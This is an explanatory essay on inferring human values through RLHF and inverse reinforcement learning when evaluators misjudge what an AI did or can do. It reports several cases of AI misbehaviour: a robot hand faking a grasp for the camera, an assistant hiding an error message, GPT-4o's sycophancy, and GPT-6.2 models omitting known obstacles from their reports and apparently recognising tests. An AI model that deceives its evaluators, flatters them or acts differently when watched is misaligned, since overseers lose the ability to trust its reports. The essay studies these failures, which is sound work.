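# Inferring human values from people who hold mistaken beliefs about the AI

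## What value learning assumes people know about the AI

In value learning, an AI system tries to infer what a person wants from their behaviour, including their choices, ratings, corrections, demonstrations and instructions. Researchers turned to it because people find it very hard to write down what they want in a form that a machine can optimise. For example, most readers can tell which of two summaries is better, but hardly any could state the rule they used. Developers therefore collect such judgements, known as feedback, and have the system infer from them what people want.

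People give feedback based on what they think the AI did, can do, will do next and is trying to do, and they are often wrong about these things. Suppose someone switches off a robot vacuum cleaner because she thinks it is about to swallow a cable, when it was actually about to steer round the cable. Her action is good evidence that she wants the cable intact. But a system that assumes she knew what the vacuum was about to do will infer that she objects to steering round cables, and her action is no evidence of that.

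### Rewards, trajectories and policies

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains the terms with a thermostat. The state is the temperature of the room, and the actions are turning the heater on or off. A reward function gives each step a number, which is 1 if the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. A policy is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each state, such as turning the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run, and its value is the total reward from that run. Training changes the policy until its trajectories have a high value on average.

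Nobody can write a chatbot's reward function in a line, as an engineer can for the thermostat, so developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first train a language model that can follow requests. They then collect people's preferences between its answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score well with the reward model. The people who supply the preferences, the evaluators, may be paid labellers or ordinary users pressing a thumbs-up button.

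RLHF became famous with ChatGPT. Lambert now describes it as one part of a longer process that also includes training on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result. AI systems also supply some of the preferences that used to come from people, though the proportion is unknown for the latest models.

### The noisy-choice formula

To learn anything from a choice, a system needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is that people tend to pick what is better by their own lights, and that they slip more often when the options are close. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give it in this form:

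P(c) = exp(β · V(c)) / Σ exp(β · V(c′))

P(c) is the probability that the person picks option c, V(c) is the expected reward of that option, and the sum runs over every option c′ open to her. The probability of an option thus rises exponentially with its expected value. The number β measures how reliably she picks the better option: at β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she almost always takes the best. With just two options, A and B, only the difference between them matters:

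P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (V(A) − V(B))))

At β = 1, a lead of one point gives A a probability of 0.73, two points 0.88, and five points 0.993. Psychologists and economists use the same rule, often calling it Boltzmann rationality, and the standard reward model for chatbots uses the two-option version. Jeon and colleagues justify it as the distribution that adds the fewest assumptions to the premise that a person settles for options that are, on average, within some fixed margin of the best.

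A value learning system applies the formula in reverse. It starts with a record of what people chose and searches for the reward function that makes those choices most probable.

The person's beliefs enter through V(c). She picks an option, and the option leads, with some probability, to one trajectory or another. Written out:

V(c) = Σ b(ξ | c) · r(ξ)

Here ξ is a trajectory, r(ξ) is its reward, and b(ξ | c) is the probability that ξ will follow if she picks c. For the formula to describe her choice, b must be the probability she assigns, since she acts on what she expects. Standard methods use the true probability or the system's best estimate of it, so they go wrong when her expectations differ.

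Jeon and colleagues call the map from options to trajectories the grounding function, and they define it for a range of feedback types. Their survey can also serve as a list of what people must know for each inference to be sound. When an evaluator compares two clips of a robot, each clip stands for itself, so she must have seen correctly what happened in both. When someone demonstrates a task, the system treats her path as her choice from all possible paths, so she must know the others and where they lead. When someone switches a robot off, the system compares stopping now with whatever the robot was going to do next, so she must know what that was, and a person rushing to switch it off may well not know.

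### Four things to be wrong about

The first assumption is that people know what the AI did. This fails when a user asks a chatbot to look something up and gives a thumbs-up to its confident answer, without having seen the web pages that the answer misreports. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this situation formally. The evaluator forms a belief about the hidden events from what she can observe, and her ratings follow the noisy-choice formula applied to that belief. A developer who trains on her ratings as if she had seen everything gets an AI that does what looks good to her. In one of the paper's examples, an assistant that hides the error message from a failed installation earns a better rating than one that lets the message appear.

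People also misjudge what the AI can or will do. Someone who thinks her chatbot cannot open files may paste in ten rows of a spreadsheet and ask for a rough estimate. She would have asked for the full analysis had she known the chatbot could do it, but in the logs she looks like a person who likes rough estimates. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025), a study of chat logs, gives a reason to expect such errors to persist: one chat window may reach a company's internal documents but not the internet, while another can freely access the user's own files, and these abilities keep changing.

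Paid evaluators' judgments also depend on how skilled they believe the AI is. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) considers a route that saves time but that only a capable agent would survive. Whether an evaluator approves of the route depends on how capable she believes the agent is.

A person may understand the AI perfectly and still be mistaken about how the world responds to its actions. Suppose a user tells a chatbot agent to wait until the last day of the month to cancel her subscription, because she believes the service cuts off access as soon as she cancels. In fact, she would keep access until the end of the month either way. If the agent treats her instruction as a plain preference, it will wrongly infer that she values cancelling late, when she only wants to keep her access.

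Shaheen, West and Zhang describe a similar case in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*. Users steer a robot away from a safe shortcut that they believe is dangerous, and the robot infers that they like long paths. They note that standard methods assume the person and the learner share one model of the environment. Their own randomised trial is evidence against this assumption, because changing people's beliefs about the ground changed the feedback they gave. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) imagine a person who wants a robot to reach a treasure on the right of a grid. She wrongly thinks that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right, so she prefers the clip in which it walks left. A learner that assumes her beliefs are correct infers that she values something on the left.

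Finally, people can hold false beliefs about what the AI aims at or does with feedback. A user might give a flattering reply a thumbs-up to be friendly, assuming that the click affects only that conversation, when it may be used in training. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT at the time, and withdrew it within days because the model had become markedly sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI does not blame false beliefs for this, but a user who knew that her click might shape the answers other people get could reasonably have clicked differently. Users have little chance of finding out how their clicks are used, since Lambert reports that some applications train on such ratings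 and others only use them to compare models.

Errors about past behaviour, ability or the environment all change b(ξ | c), the trajectories that a person expects. An error about how feedback is used also changes what she thinks her options are. For example, she may think she is choosing whether to thank the system, when the system records a choice between more and less of the same behaviour.

### Her model of the AI, and its model of her

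Two different models are easy to confuse. The person's mental model of the AI is whatever she believes about how it works, what it can do and what it aims at. The learning system's feedback model of the person is its assumption about how her values and beliefs produce her feedback. The noisy-choice formula with a specific value of b is a feedback model.

A person's mental model can be badly wrong without misleading the system, provided the system allows for the mistake. In an essay on learning preferences from behaviour, Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who travels to a café that has already closed. A system that assumes she knew it was closed has to find another motive for the trip, such as a fondness for walks. A system that allows for her not knowing can correctly infer that she wanted a drink. The first system's feedback model is misspecified, meaning it does not match how she came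 to act.

The harm from misspecification depends on its kind and size. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies systems that are wrong about which options a person had. In the most extreme case, her feedback is the worst of the options the system thinks she had, judged by her true reward function, so the system updates towards the opposite of what she wants. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that even a tiny error in the feedback model can ruin the inferred reward if the error falls on exactly the actions in the data.

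They regard that as an unlikely accident and prove a more hopeful theorem for ordinary cases. Roughly, if raising the reward of an option never makes a person less inclined to choose it, the expected error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the feedback model. This bound is reassuring when the feedback model is nearly right, but it guarantees much less when the model leaves out a large false belief.

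### Booking a trip

A user needs to book a trip. Booking it herself is worth 4 to her, because she gets the trip but loses an evening. Delegating it to an AI assistant is worth 10 if the assistant succeeds and −10 if it fails, say by buying non-refundable tickets for the wrong week. She thinks it succeeds 60% of the time, so she expects delegating to be worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. The true rate is 95%, which makes delegating worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9.

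With β = 1, she books the trip herself with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−2)), or about 0.88. A learner that assumes she knows the true success rate predicts a probability of only 1 / (1 + exp(5)), or about 0.007.

The learner cannot explain this as noise, because lowering β raises the predicted probability that she books for herself only towards one half, and she does so far more often than that. As long as the learner assumes her beliefs are correct, it can only adjust its estimate of her values. If it allows for the possibility that she dislikes delegating as such, the best fit is a dislike worth 7 points, which lowers the value of delegating from 9 to the 2 that her choices imply. It needs few trips to reach this estimate, because a single self-made booking is about 130 times as probable if she has this dislike as if she has none.

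Other wrong answers fit just as well. If the learner revises its estimate of how bad a failed booking is for her, it arrives at −150 instead of −10, because 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 150 is also 2. The learner cannot tell from her bookings which account is true. Researchers have proved in general form that values and beliefs can be confused in this way.

The accounts lead the system to behave differently later. With a seven-point dislike in its reward function, it would not offer to book for her even if the assistant never failed, since 10 − 7 = 3 is less than 4. With failure at −150, it would make the offer once failures became rare. Until then, it would guard against a botched booking as if it were fifteen times as bad as she finds it.

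A learner that models her as believing the success rate is 60% needs neither explanation. Her choices imply that delegating is worth 2 to her, which is what her actual values give at that rate. But this feedback model has to be updated when her belief changes. If she learns that the rate is 95% and starts to delegate, a learner still using 60% will make the opposite mistake and infer a seven-point liking for delegating that she doesn't have. Someone also has to find out that she believes 60%, which can't be determined from her bookings alone.

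A system can take such feedback at face value, reinterpret it, correct the belief behind it, or ask the person what she wants. If the assistant takes her bookings at face value, it will learn to leave her alone, and she will keep losing evenings. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose reinterpreting feedback as a judgement of the behaviour the evaluator believed she saw. If an evaluator praised a robot hand because she thought it had grasped a ball, when it was only in front of the ball, the system should learn that she likes grasping. Applied to the trip, this means treating her choice as a judgement of an assistant that is 60% reliable. That leaves open whether a 95% reliable assistant may act on values she has never knowingly applied to it. Correcting her belief avoids this problem, provided she has reason to trust what an assistant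 says about its own reliability. Asking her takes some of her time, and her answer will also depend on her beliefs about the AI.

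## Why choices alone cannot separate values from beliefs

Ruth, the user from the trip example, and Anna, another user, both assign −10 to a failed booking and 4 to booking the trip themselves. A successful delegated booking is worth 10 to Ruth, and she thinks the assistant succeeds 60% of the time, so delegating is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 to her. Anna knows the true rate is 95%. She enjoys picking flights and hotels, and a trip that the assistant books correctly is worth only about 2.63 to her. Delegating is therefore worth 0.95 × 2.63 − 0.05 × 10 to Anna, which is also about 2.

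Both women book for themselves 88% of the time, and a learner that watched a thousand of their trips would find no difference between them beyond chance. But they want different things. If the assistant took over all the bookings, Ruth would gain 5 points a trip, because delegating is really worth 9 to her, while Anna would lose 2.

### What would tell them apart

Suppose airlines raise their fees, so that a failed booking now costs 20 instead of 10, and both women know it. Ruth expects failure 40% of the time, so delegating loses 0.4 × 10 = 4 points of value for her and falls to −2. Anna expects failure 5% of the time, so it loses only 0.5 for her and falls to 1.5. In general, if p is the success rate a user believes in, s the value of success and L the loss from failure, delegating is worth

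V = p · s − (1 − p) · L

Each extra point of loss lowers V by 1 − p, regardless of s. The learner can therefore infer a user's belief from the size of her reaction, then use that belief to infer s from her earlier choices.

This test would be slow. At β = 1, Anna now delegates about 7.6% of her trips and Ruth about 0.25%, so there is a one-in-five chance that Anna will not have delegated once after twenty trips. Reducing the cost of failure works much better. If the assistant buys only fully refundable tickets and a failure costs nothing, delegating is worth 6 to Ruth and 2.5 to Anna. Ruth will then delegate 88% of the time and Anna 18%.

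Both tests require the learner to already know how much the change in cost matters to the user, which the dollar amount alone does not determine. Suppose Clara knows the true success rate, values success at about 6.3, and minds each lost dollar eight times as much as Ruth does. Her 5% chance of failure, weighted by eight, has the same effect as Ruth's 40%, so she reacts to every change in the fee exactly as Ruth does.

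The learner must also know β. A user with β = 8 who knows the true rate and values success at about 4.5 is again indistinguishable from Ruth at every fee, because she responds eight times as strongly to each point of value. The learner can measure β separately by changing the value of booking for oneself by a known amount, since that change does not depend on beliefs about the assistant. The user's belief must also stay the same while the fee changes. If Ruth takes the refundable tickets as a sign that the assistant often fails, the calculation will be wrong.

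### Any behaviour fits any values

The learner above assumes that users weigh outcomes by their probability and tend to choose what they expect to be better. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what a learner can find out without that assumption. They divide a person into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour and includes her reasoning, biases and false beliefs. Her behaviour is a policy π, and a pair (p, R) fits it if p(R) = π.

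Even if the learner knows the person's policy π perfectly, for every situation the person could be in, every reward function fits it. This is because, for any reward function R, we can pair R with a planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives. An AI that knows only the person's behaviour therefore cannot rule out a very bad mistake. Whatever policy the AI adopts, under some possible reward function that policy is at least half as bad as the worst policy could be under any reward function.

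Scientists often face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and they show that three absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair that fits:

- The person wants nothing, and her planner outputs her behaviour regardless.
- Her reward is 1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, and her planner always takes the highest immediate reward.
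- Her reward is −1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, and her planner always takes the lowest immediate reward.

This is because any pair that fits the person's behaviour can generate it, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Each absurd pair is just the behaviour plus a few lines of code. In the second absurd pair, Ruth has no false belief and books her own trips because she wants to book them herself.

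Simplicity also fails to distinguish a sensible pair from its mirror image, in which the person has the opposite of her real values and always acts against them. The noisy-choice formula has the same symmetry, because changing the sign of β and all the values leaves every probability the same.

The absurd pairs are provably simple in any reasonable programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the true pair is more complex, and they support this with informal arguments. For instance, the true pair has to specify how much an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay for chocolate, and people disagree about what counts as a bias. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that someone could rig a language to make the true pair the shortest, but only if they already knew which pair was true. They also argue that penalising explanations that take long to compute does not remove the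 problem.

People work out what others want all the time. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that they can do so because they share "normative assumptions" about what a sensible person wants and how she reasons. No amount of observation would supply these assumptions, but under the theorem, a system could still learn values if it started with good ones. Researchers have since proved that values can be recovered under particular assumptions about people's beliefs, and some algorithms infer beliefs and values together.

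Their poker example shows how an ordinary assumption helps. Alice has a strong hand that only one unlikely holding could beat, but Bob is playing with great confidence. She calls his bet. She may want the money and be going by the odds, or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win and believe, because of his confidence, that he will. The two reward functions are exact opposites. In practice, they note, one could watch what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards.

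The assistant can do the same for Ruth and Anna by showing each a finished, correct booking and letting her accept or decline it. The success rate no longer matters. Ruth compares 10 with 4 and nearly always accepts, while Anna compares 2.6 with 4 and usually declines.

### Asking people what they expect

Economists met this problem long before AI researchers did. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, illustrates it with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts the split or leaves both with nothing. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters had taken this as evidence that people care about fairness. Manski worked out the best offer for six kinds of proposer, who differ in what they want and in how they expect the other player to respond. With $100 to split, the offers are:

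| Expected chance that the other player accepts | Proposer wants money for herself | Proposer cares equally about both payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from 50% at $0 to 100% at $50 | $25 | $50 |
| Rises from 0% at $0 to 100% at $50 | $50 | $50 |
| Rises from 0% at $0 to 100% at $100 | $50 | $67 |

Four of the six offer half, and two of those four are purely selfish. An even split is therefore weak evidence of fairness unless the experimenter knows what the proposer expected.

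Economists usually assumed that people's expectations are correct, and standard value learning makes the same assumption. Manski finds this implausible. Young people deciding whether to study, for example, would have to know how education affects earnings, which labour economists themselves disagree about. The assumption can also lead to false conclusions about values. If young people ignore their own ability when they estimate what a degree will earn them, a researcher who assumes they take it into account may conclude that they do not care about earnings.

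His remedy is to ask people for their expectations as probabilities and combine the answers with data on their choices. *Expectations Data in Structural Microeconomic Models* (Koşar and O'Dea, 2022) reviews the research that followed. One large American survey asks people for the percent chance that they will live to 75 and for the amount they expect to receive from Social Security, the public pension. Someone who saves little may be impatient or may be counting on a generous pension. If economists know what pension she expects, they can tell these explanations apart with weaker assumptions.

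For the trip, the assistant could ask the user how many bookings out of a hundred they think it would get right. An answer of 60 suggests the user is like Ruth, and 95 suggests they are like Anna. By Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, the answer is just more behaviour, so it helps only if the learner assumes that people report the probabilities they act on. That assumption is much milder than assuming everyone knows the true rate, and it is easier to check. The answer may also be vague, in which case Manski suggests letting people give a range.

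Beliefs also change. Koşar and O'Dea point out that if a model records expectations without explaining how people form them, those expectations will stay fixed in the model when circumstances change. Ruth's 60% may be out of date after three good bookings.

### What a wrong feedback model costs

Since a learner has to assume something about people's beliefs, it matters how much harm a wrong assumption does. Hong and colleagues applied their bound on the error in the inferred reward to false beliefs about how the world responds to actions. The gap between the assumed and the actual choice probabilities is at most

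2 · |A| · R_max · Δ / (1 − γ)²

Here |A| is the number of available actions, R_max is the largest possible reward, and Δ is the largest error in the person's beliefs about what an action leads to. The number γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of a reward one step later relative to a reward now. The bound grows in proportion to Δ, but at γ = 0.99 the last factor multiplies it by 10,000, so the bound is too loose to guarantee much for tasks with distant consequences.

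Their simulations were more encouraging than the formula. In one, a person on a grid chose between a small reward nearby and a larger one farther away, beyond pools of lava, and she underestimated how often she would slip. The error in the inferred reward grew steadily as her belief became less accurate. They also had ten people play Lunar Lander, a game in which players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the landing pad. The learner's estimate of where they were trying to land improved as the feedback model came closer to how they really played. In both tasks, however, the learner had to infer only one unknown number. The theory also assumes that only one reward function fits the data best, and the example of Ruth and Anna shows that this assumption easily fails when beliefs are unknown.

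In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) ask which errors are harmless, given unlimited data. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from behaviour. If a learner uses the noisy-choice formula with the wrong β, the inferred reward function still ranks all policies correctly, because the error only scales the rewards. The wrong β did harm in the trip example because the learner there used β to work out a belief. A learner that only needs to find the best policy can tolerate many more errors, as long as the person takes the truly best action more often than any other.

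Ruth fails that test because she rarely delegates, even though delegating is best for her. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that a learner with a wrong account of how actions lead to outcomes is no longer guaranteed to find the best policy, and this holds for all the standard models of behaviour. They add that a nearly right account would presumably give a nearly right answer, but they leave that question open.

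Their follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), is less reassuring because it concludes that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors. Skalse and Abate also criticise Hong and colleagues for measuring error by the numerical distance between reward functions. Suppose one reward function gives apples 0.001 and pears −0.001, and another gives the reverse. The two are almost identical numerically, but maximising them leads to opposite choices. Skalse and Abate instead use a distance that is zero only when two reward functions rank all policies in the same way.

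The two groups disagree less than it seems, because Hong and colleagues describe what tends to happen in small tasks with natural errors, while Skalse and Abate describe what a developer can guarantee. Neither result offers much protection against a false belief as large as Ruth's.

### Options a person does not know about or cannot use

A learner can also be wrong about which options a person had. In *I Know What You Meant*, Jonnavittula and Losey (2020) imagine someone using a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry coffee. She wants to keep the cup upright, but the controls are hard to use, and even her best attempt spills three quarters of the coffee. A robot that assumes she could have made any movement would infer that she wanted to spill it.

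"Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference" considers a person who always chooses the best option she has, and proves that it matters whether a robot assumes she had too many options or too few. If it assumes too many, it becomes overconfident, and in the worst case it becomes certain of the wrong reward function. If it assumes too few, it stays too uncertain, and in the worst case it learns nothing. The paper recommends erring towards too few, by comparing what she did only with similar or simpler movements.

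Waiting for her to reveal her options does not work, because she is trying to show good movements. Even with only two options and β = 5, the chance that she shows the worse one at least once in 50 demonstrations is at most 29%.

Their proofs concern physical skill, but an option someone does not know about is as unavailable to her as one she cannot carry out. The user who pastes ten rows into a chatbot because she thinks it cannot open files never rejected the full analysis. A cautious learner would leave the full analysis out of the comparison and infer less about whether she prefers rough estimates. But it would also learn little from a user who knew about file uploads and wanted a rough estimate.

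### When a false belief makes choices more informative

A person's false belief can help the learner, provided that the learner models the belief correctly. If Ruth knew the true success rate, she would delegate 99.3% of her trips if she valued success at 10 and 99.9% if she valued it at 12, so her choices would hardly reveal which value she held. Because she believes the rate is 60%, she delegates 12% of her trips if the value is 10 and 31% if it is 12, and a learner that models her belief correctly can tell the two values apart quite quickly.

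Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) show in *Human irrationality* that many kinds of error can make a person's preferences easier to infer. In one of their examples, a person on a slippery grid has two rewards near a hole. Someone with accurate beliefs moves away from the hole whichever reward she prefers, but an optimist heads for her favourite, which reveals her preference. In a driving simulation, a driver who planned far ahead merged in much the same way whatever her taste for speed, so the learner could infer almost nothing from her behaviour. A driver who planned only a short way ahead overtook only when she cared enough about speed, so her preference was easier to infer.

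The benefit disappears if the learner gets the error wrong. When Chan and colleagues had the learner treat biased people as merely noisy, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial guess. In many cases the learner needed to know only the kind of error, not its exact size, which suggests that even a rough idea of what users believe is useful. Chan and colleagues simulated all the people in these tests. They explain that checking the results with real people would have required knowing those people's true reward functions, and finding those is the problem they were studying.

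### People who teach and people who simply act

People's beliefs about how an AI learns also shape their behaviour. Suppose a robot knows that it may use the pavement and watches someone to find out whether it may also cross the grass. If the grass is allowed, someone who is simply walking somewhere might take either route, but someone who is trying to teach the robot will cross the grass to show that it is allowed. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, call the first person literal and the second pedagogic.

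Now the robot sees someone take the pavement. If it started with even odds that grass is allowed and assumes she is simply walking, it lowers that probability to one third. If it assumes she is teaching, it concludes that grass is forbidden, since a teacher would have crossed the grass if it were allowed. That conclusion is unwarranted if she did not know the robot was learning from her.

Milli and Dragan prove that it is safer for a robot to assume that people are simply pursuing their own goals than to assume that they are trying to teach it. A robot that makes the first assumption does at least as well with a teacher as with someone who isn't teaching, because the teacher chooses actions that help such a robot. With someone who isn't teaching, it does at least as well as a robot that expects teaching, because its assumption is correct. Failing to recognize a teacher is therefore never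 worse than wrongly expecting teaching.

They then tested both robots on data from 60 online workers, who moved across a grid of coloured tiles that were either safe or lost them points. Some workers earned points only for their own moves. Others knew that another person would learn from their moves, and they earned that person's points too. The robot that assumed no teaching inferred the safe colours more accurately from people who were simply playing. It also did slightly better with people who were teaching, though that difference was not statistically significant. One reason is that people taught inconsistently. The teaching model fit only 70% of the would-be teachers better than the literal model did. Inconsistency explained only part of the result, and Milli and Dragan suspect that people also departed from the teaching model in ways nobody had identified. These workers believed they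 were teaching a person, so people who know they are teaching a machine might behave differently.

Giving the robot a more accurate model of the teachers did not help. Milli and Dragan show why with a small made-up dataset. One model makes the observed behaviour four times as probable as a rival model does, yet assigns a lower probability to the true goals, 1/8 against 4/27. It fits the behaviour better because it more accurately predicts how often people take an action that only one goal could explain. That action reveals the goal under either model, so predicting it better does not help identify the goal. A developer who improves a feedback model until it predicts users' clicks very well may therefore be no closer to knowing the users' values. To check, the developer needs some people whose values are already known, as in this experiment, where the researchers set the points themselves.

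## Learning from evaluators who misjudge what the AI did

In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind tried to teach a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. They used an early form of RLHF, in which a person compared pairs of short video clips. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the ball, which made it look to evaluators as if it were grasping the ball. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers fixed this by drawing thick white lines in the scene to make depth easier to judge.

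The evaluators gave sensible feedback on what they thought they saw. The algorithm applied that feedback to what the hand had actually done, so it rewarded hovering in front of the ball as if the hand were holding it. The white lines were enough to fix this because the researchers had noticed the mistake and knew its cause.

Such mistakes are harder to notice when an AI works on a long task and the evaluator sees little besides the AI's own report. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026, and Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) summarizes OpenAI's safety report on them. On most alignment tests they performed about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra, but they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. The full report, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), has a section headed "Blocker Deception". Test results may understate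 the problem in ordinary use, because GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing when it was being tested. Mowshowitz expects such tests to become more misleading over time.

If an AI cannot find a file it needs and leaves this out of its report, an evaluator who reads the report will probably believe the work went smoothly and rate it accordingly. Training on such ratings favours reports that leave obstacles out, though these omissions can also have other causes. Experiments with human evaluators have found that RLHF can make wrong answers more convincing.

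### Features, beliefs and two kinds of return

Lang and Forré want the learner to attribute the evaluator's praise to the grasp she thought she saw, and they work out when this lets the learner recover her values. They describe behaviour by its features, meaning the properties of a trajectory that matter to her. For the robot hand, two features are enough: grasping the ball and hovering in front of it.

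Each trajectory ξ has a true strength for each feature ω, written λ(ξ, ω). The evaluator sees an observation o, such as a video, and forms a belief about how strongly each feature is present, written ε(o, ω). R(ω) is the value she places on one unit of the feature. These give two sums over all the features:

G(ξ) = Σ λ(ξ, ω) · R(ω)

F(o) = Σ ε(o, ω) · R(ω)

G(ξ) is the return, or what the trajectory is really worth to her. Her feedback is F(o), what the trajectory seems to be worth from what she saw. Both sums use the same R, so her feedback carries information about her values even when she has misjudged the behaviour.

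An evaluator's beliefs can be wrong even when she sees everything the AI did. For example, someone may read every line of a mathematical proof and still be unable to tell whether it is correct. The framework therefore covers evaluators who lack the skill to judge what they see, as well as those who can't see everything.

For most of the theory, Lang and Forré assume that the learner knows λ and ε and has an exact rating for every observation, so that only R is unknown. Inferring R then means solving a set of equations. One of their examples is a system that writes stories for a child who cares about four features. She hears four stories and rates them:

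| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear plot | Scariness | Moral lessons | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Stories B and D contain only non-linear plot and moral lessons, and their ratings fit only if she values a unit of non-linear plot at 2 and a unit of moral lessons at −1. Given those values, we can infer from story A's rating that she values rule-breaking at −2, and from story C's that she values scariness at 1. These four ratings are enough to predict how much she would like any other story.

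### What the feedback leaves open

The equations do not always have a single solution. Suppose R fits all the feedback, and consider R + D, where D(ω) is the change in the value of feature ω. Replacing R with R + D changes the evaluator's predicted rating of observation o by Σ ε(o, ω) · D(ω). If that sum is zero for every observation, the learner cannot tell R from R + D using her ratings. Conversely, any two reward functions that fit the same ratings differ by such a D.

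The return of a trajectory changes by a different sum, Σ λ(ξ, ω) · D(ω), which may be large even when all the ratings stay the same. The ambiguity is the set of all such changes in return:

Amb = { Σ λ(·, ω) · D(ω) : D is in V, and Σ ε(o, ω) · D(ω) = 0 for every o }

The ambiguity that the evaluator's feedback leaves about returns is Amb = Λ(ker E ∩ V). Here E maps rewards to feedback, ker E is the set of rewards that E maps to zero feedback, V is the set of valid rewards (those the developer has not ruled out in advance), and Λ maps rewards to returns. The formula does not include the evaluator's actual values, so a developer who knows how the evaluator will interpret the observations can work out what the feedback will leave open before collecting any of it.

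Suppose a grasp is worth 10 to the evaluator of the robot hand, and hovering is worth −2 because it wastes time. With one camera, every video of hovering looks like grasping, so she always believes that grasping has strength 1 and hovering has strength 0, and she gives a rating of 10. A standard learner that uses the hand's true position infers that hovering is worth 10. A learner that models her belief infers that grasping is worth 10, but it cannot infer the value of hovering, because her ratings would be the same whether hovering were worth −2 or 1,000.

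The second learner leaves open the question that the standard learner answers wrongly. This helps only if the developer acts on that uncertainty, because a learner that fills the gap with a high reward estimate will still train the hand to hover.

A second camera at the side shows the gap between the hand and the ball. The evaluator can then recognise hovering and gives it −2, which removes the ambiguity. She can still misread videos from the front camera, because the learner knows that she mistakes hovering for grasping in them. Lang and Forré make the same point about a person who reviews code and misses a security hole. If she never notices a hole in any of the code she rates, her feedback is consistent with a reward function that favours security holes. Once she has noticed a hole in one piece of code and rated it, the learner can recover her values, even though she still misses the original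 hole.

### When the ambiguity disappears

Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if every valid change in reward that leaves all the feedback the same also leaves the return of every trajectory the same. In symbols:

ker E ∩ V ⊆ ker Λ

They prove that a model is complete if the true feature strengths of every trajectory are a weighted sum of the strengths she believes in across the observations:

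λ(ξ, ω) = Σ Z(ξ, o) · ε(o, ω) for every feature ω

The sum runs over the observations, and the weights Z may be negative. The same weights then convert her feedback into true returns:

G(ξ) = Σ Z(ξ, o) · F(o)

The condition is also necessary if the developer has not ruled out any rewards in advance. It is easy to meet with two cameras. For a hovering trajectory, the side video gets a weight of 1 and the front video gets a weight of 0.

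This condition does not require the evaluator to be right, or even sure, about any single video. Suppose the front camera leaves her 80% confident that she is seeing a grasp, so her belief strengths are 0.8 for grasping and 0.2 for hovering. Her rating is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−2) = 7.6. With this camera alone, her doubt makes the learner's problem harder, because the value of grasping is now undetermined too. Values of 10 and −2 fit her rating, but so do 9.5 and 0, or 7.6 for both. Suppose she also sees a blurry side video that leaves her evenly split, which she rates 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4. Only 10 and −2 fit both ratings, so the learner recovers the value of hovering even though she was never sure she had seen it.

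The weakness is that the learner must know the 0.8 and the 0.5. If it wrongly thinks she was 60% confident of a grasp in the side video, it infers that grasping is worth 11.2 and hovering −6.8. If it thinks she was 40% confident, it infers 9.4 and 0.4, so hovering appears slightly good. The theorem assumes exact knowledge of her beliefs, and Lang and Forré leave the case of approximate knowledge to future work. The example suggests that a version for that case will need observations she interprets in clearly different ways, because small errors about her beliefs change the inferred values most when the observations look alike to her.

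General knowledge about people can sometimes replace missing observations. If the developer knows that children who like scary stories dislike moral lessons to the same degree, and vice versa, the child doesn't need to hear story C. In another of Lang and Forré's examples, a robot hand moves around a grid of four squares and should press a button, but the evaluator can't see whether the hand is in the upper or lower row. Her feedback can't rule out a reward function that gives +1 for pressing in one position and −1 for pressing in its mirror image, because the two look the same to her and she thinks they are equally likely. If the developer assumes that she doesn't care whether the scene is mirrored and that only presses can earn reward, her feedback is enough to determine the rest of the reward function.

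These assumptions are as risky as any other part of a feedback model. If the child likes both scariness and moral lessons, the learner will get her taste for scariness wrong. It will have no sign of the error, because her ratings of the other three stories fit perfectly.

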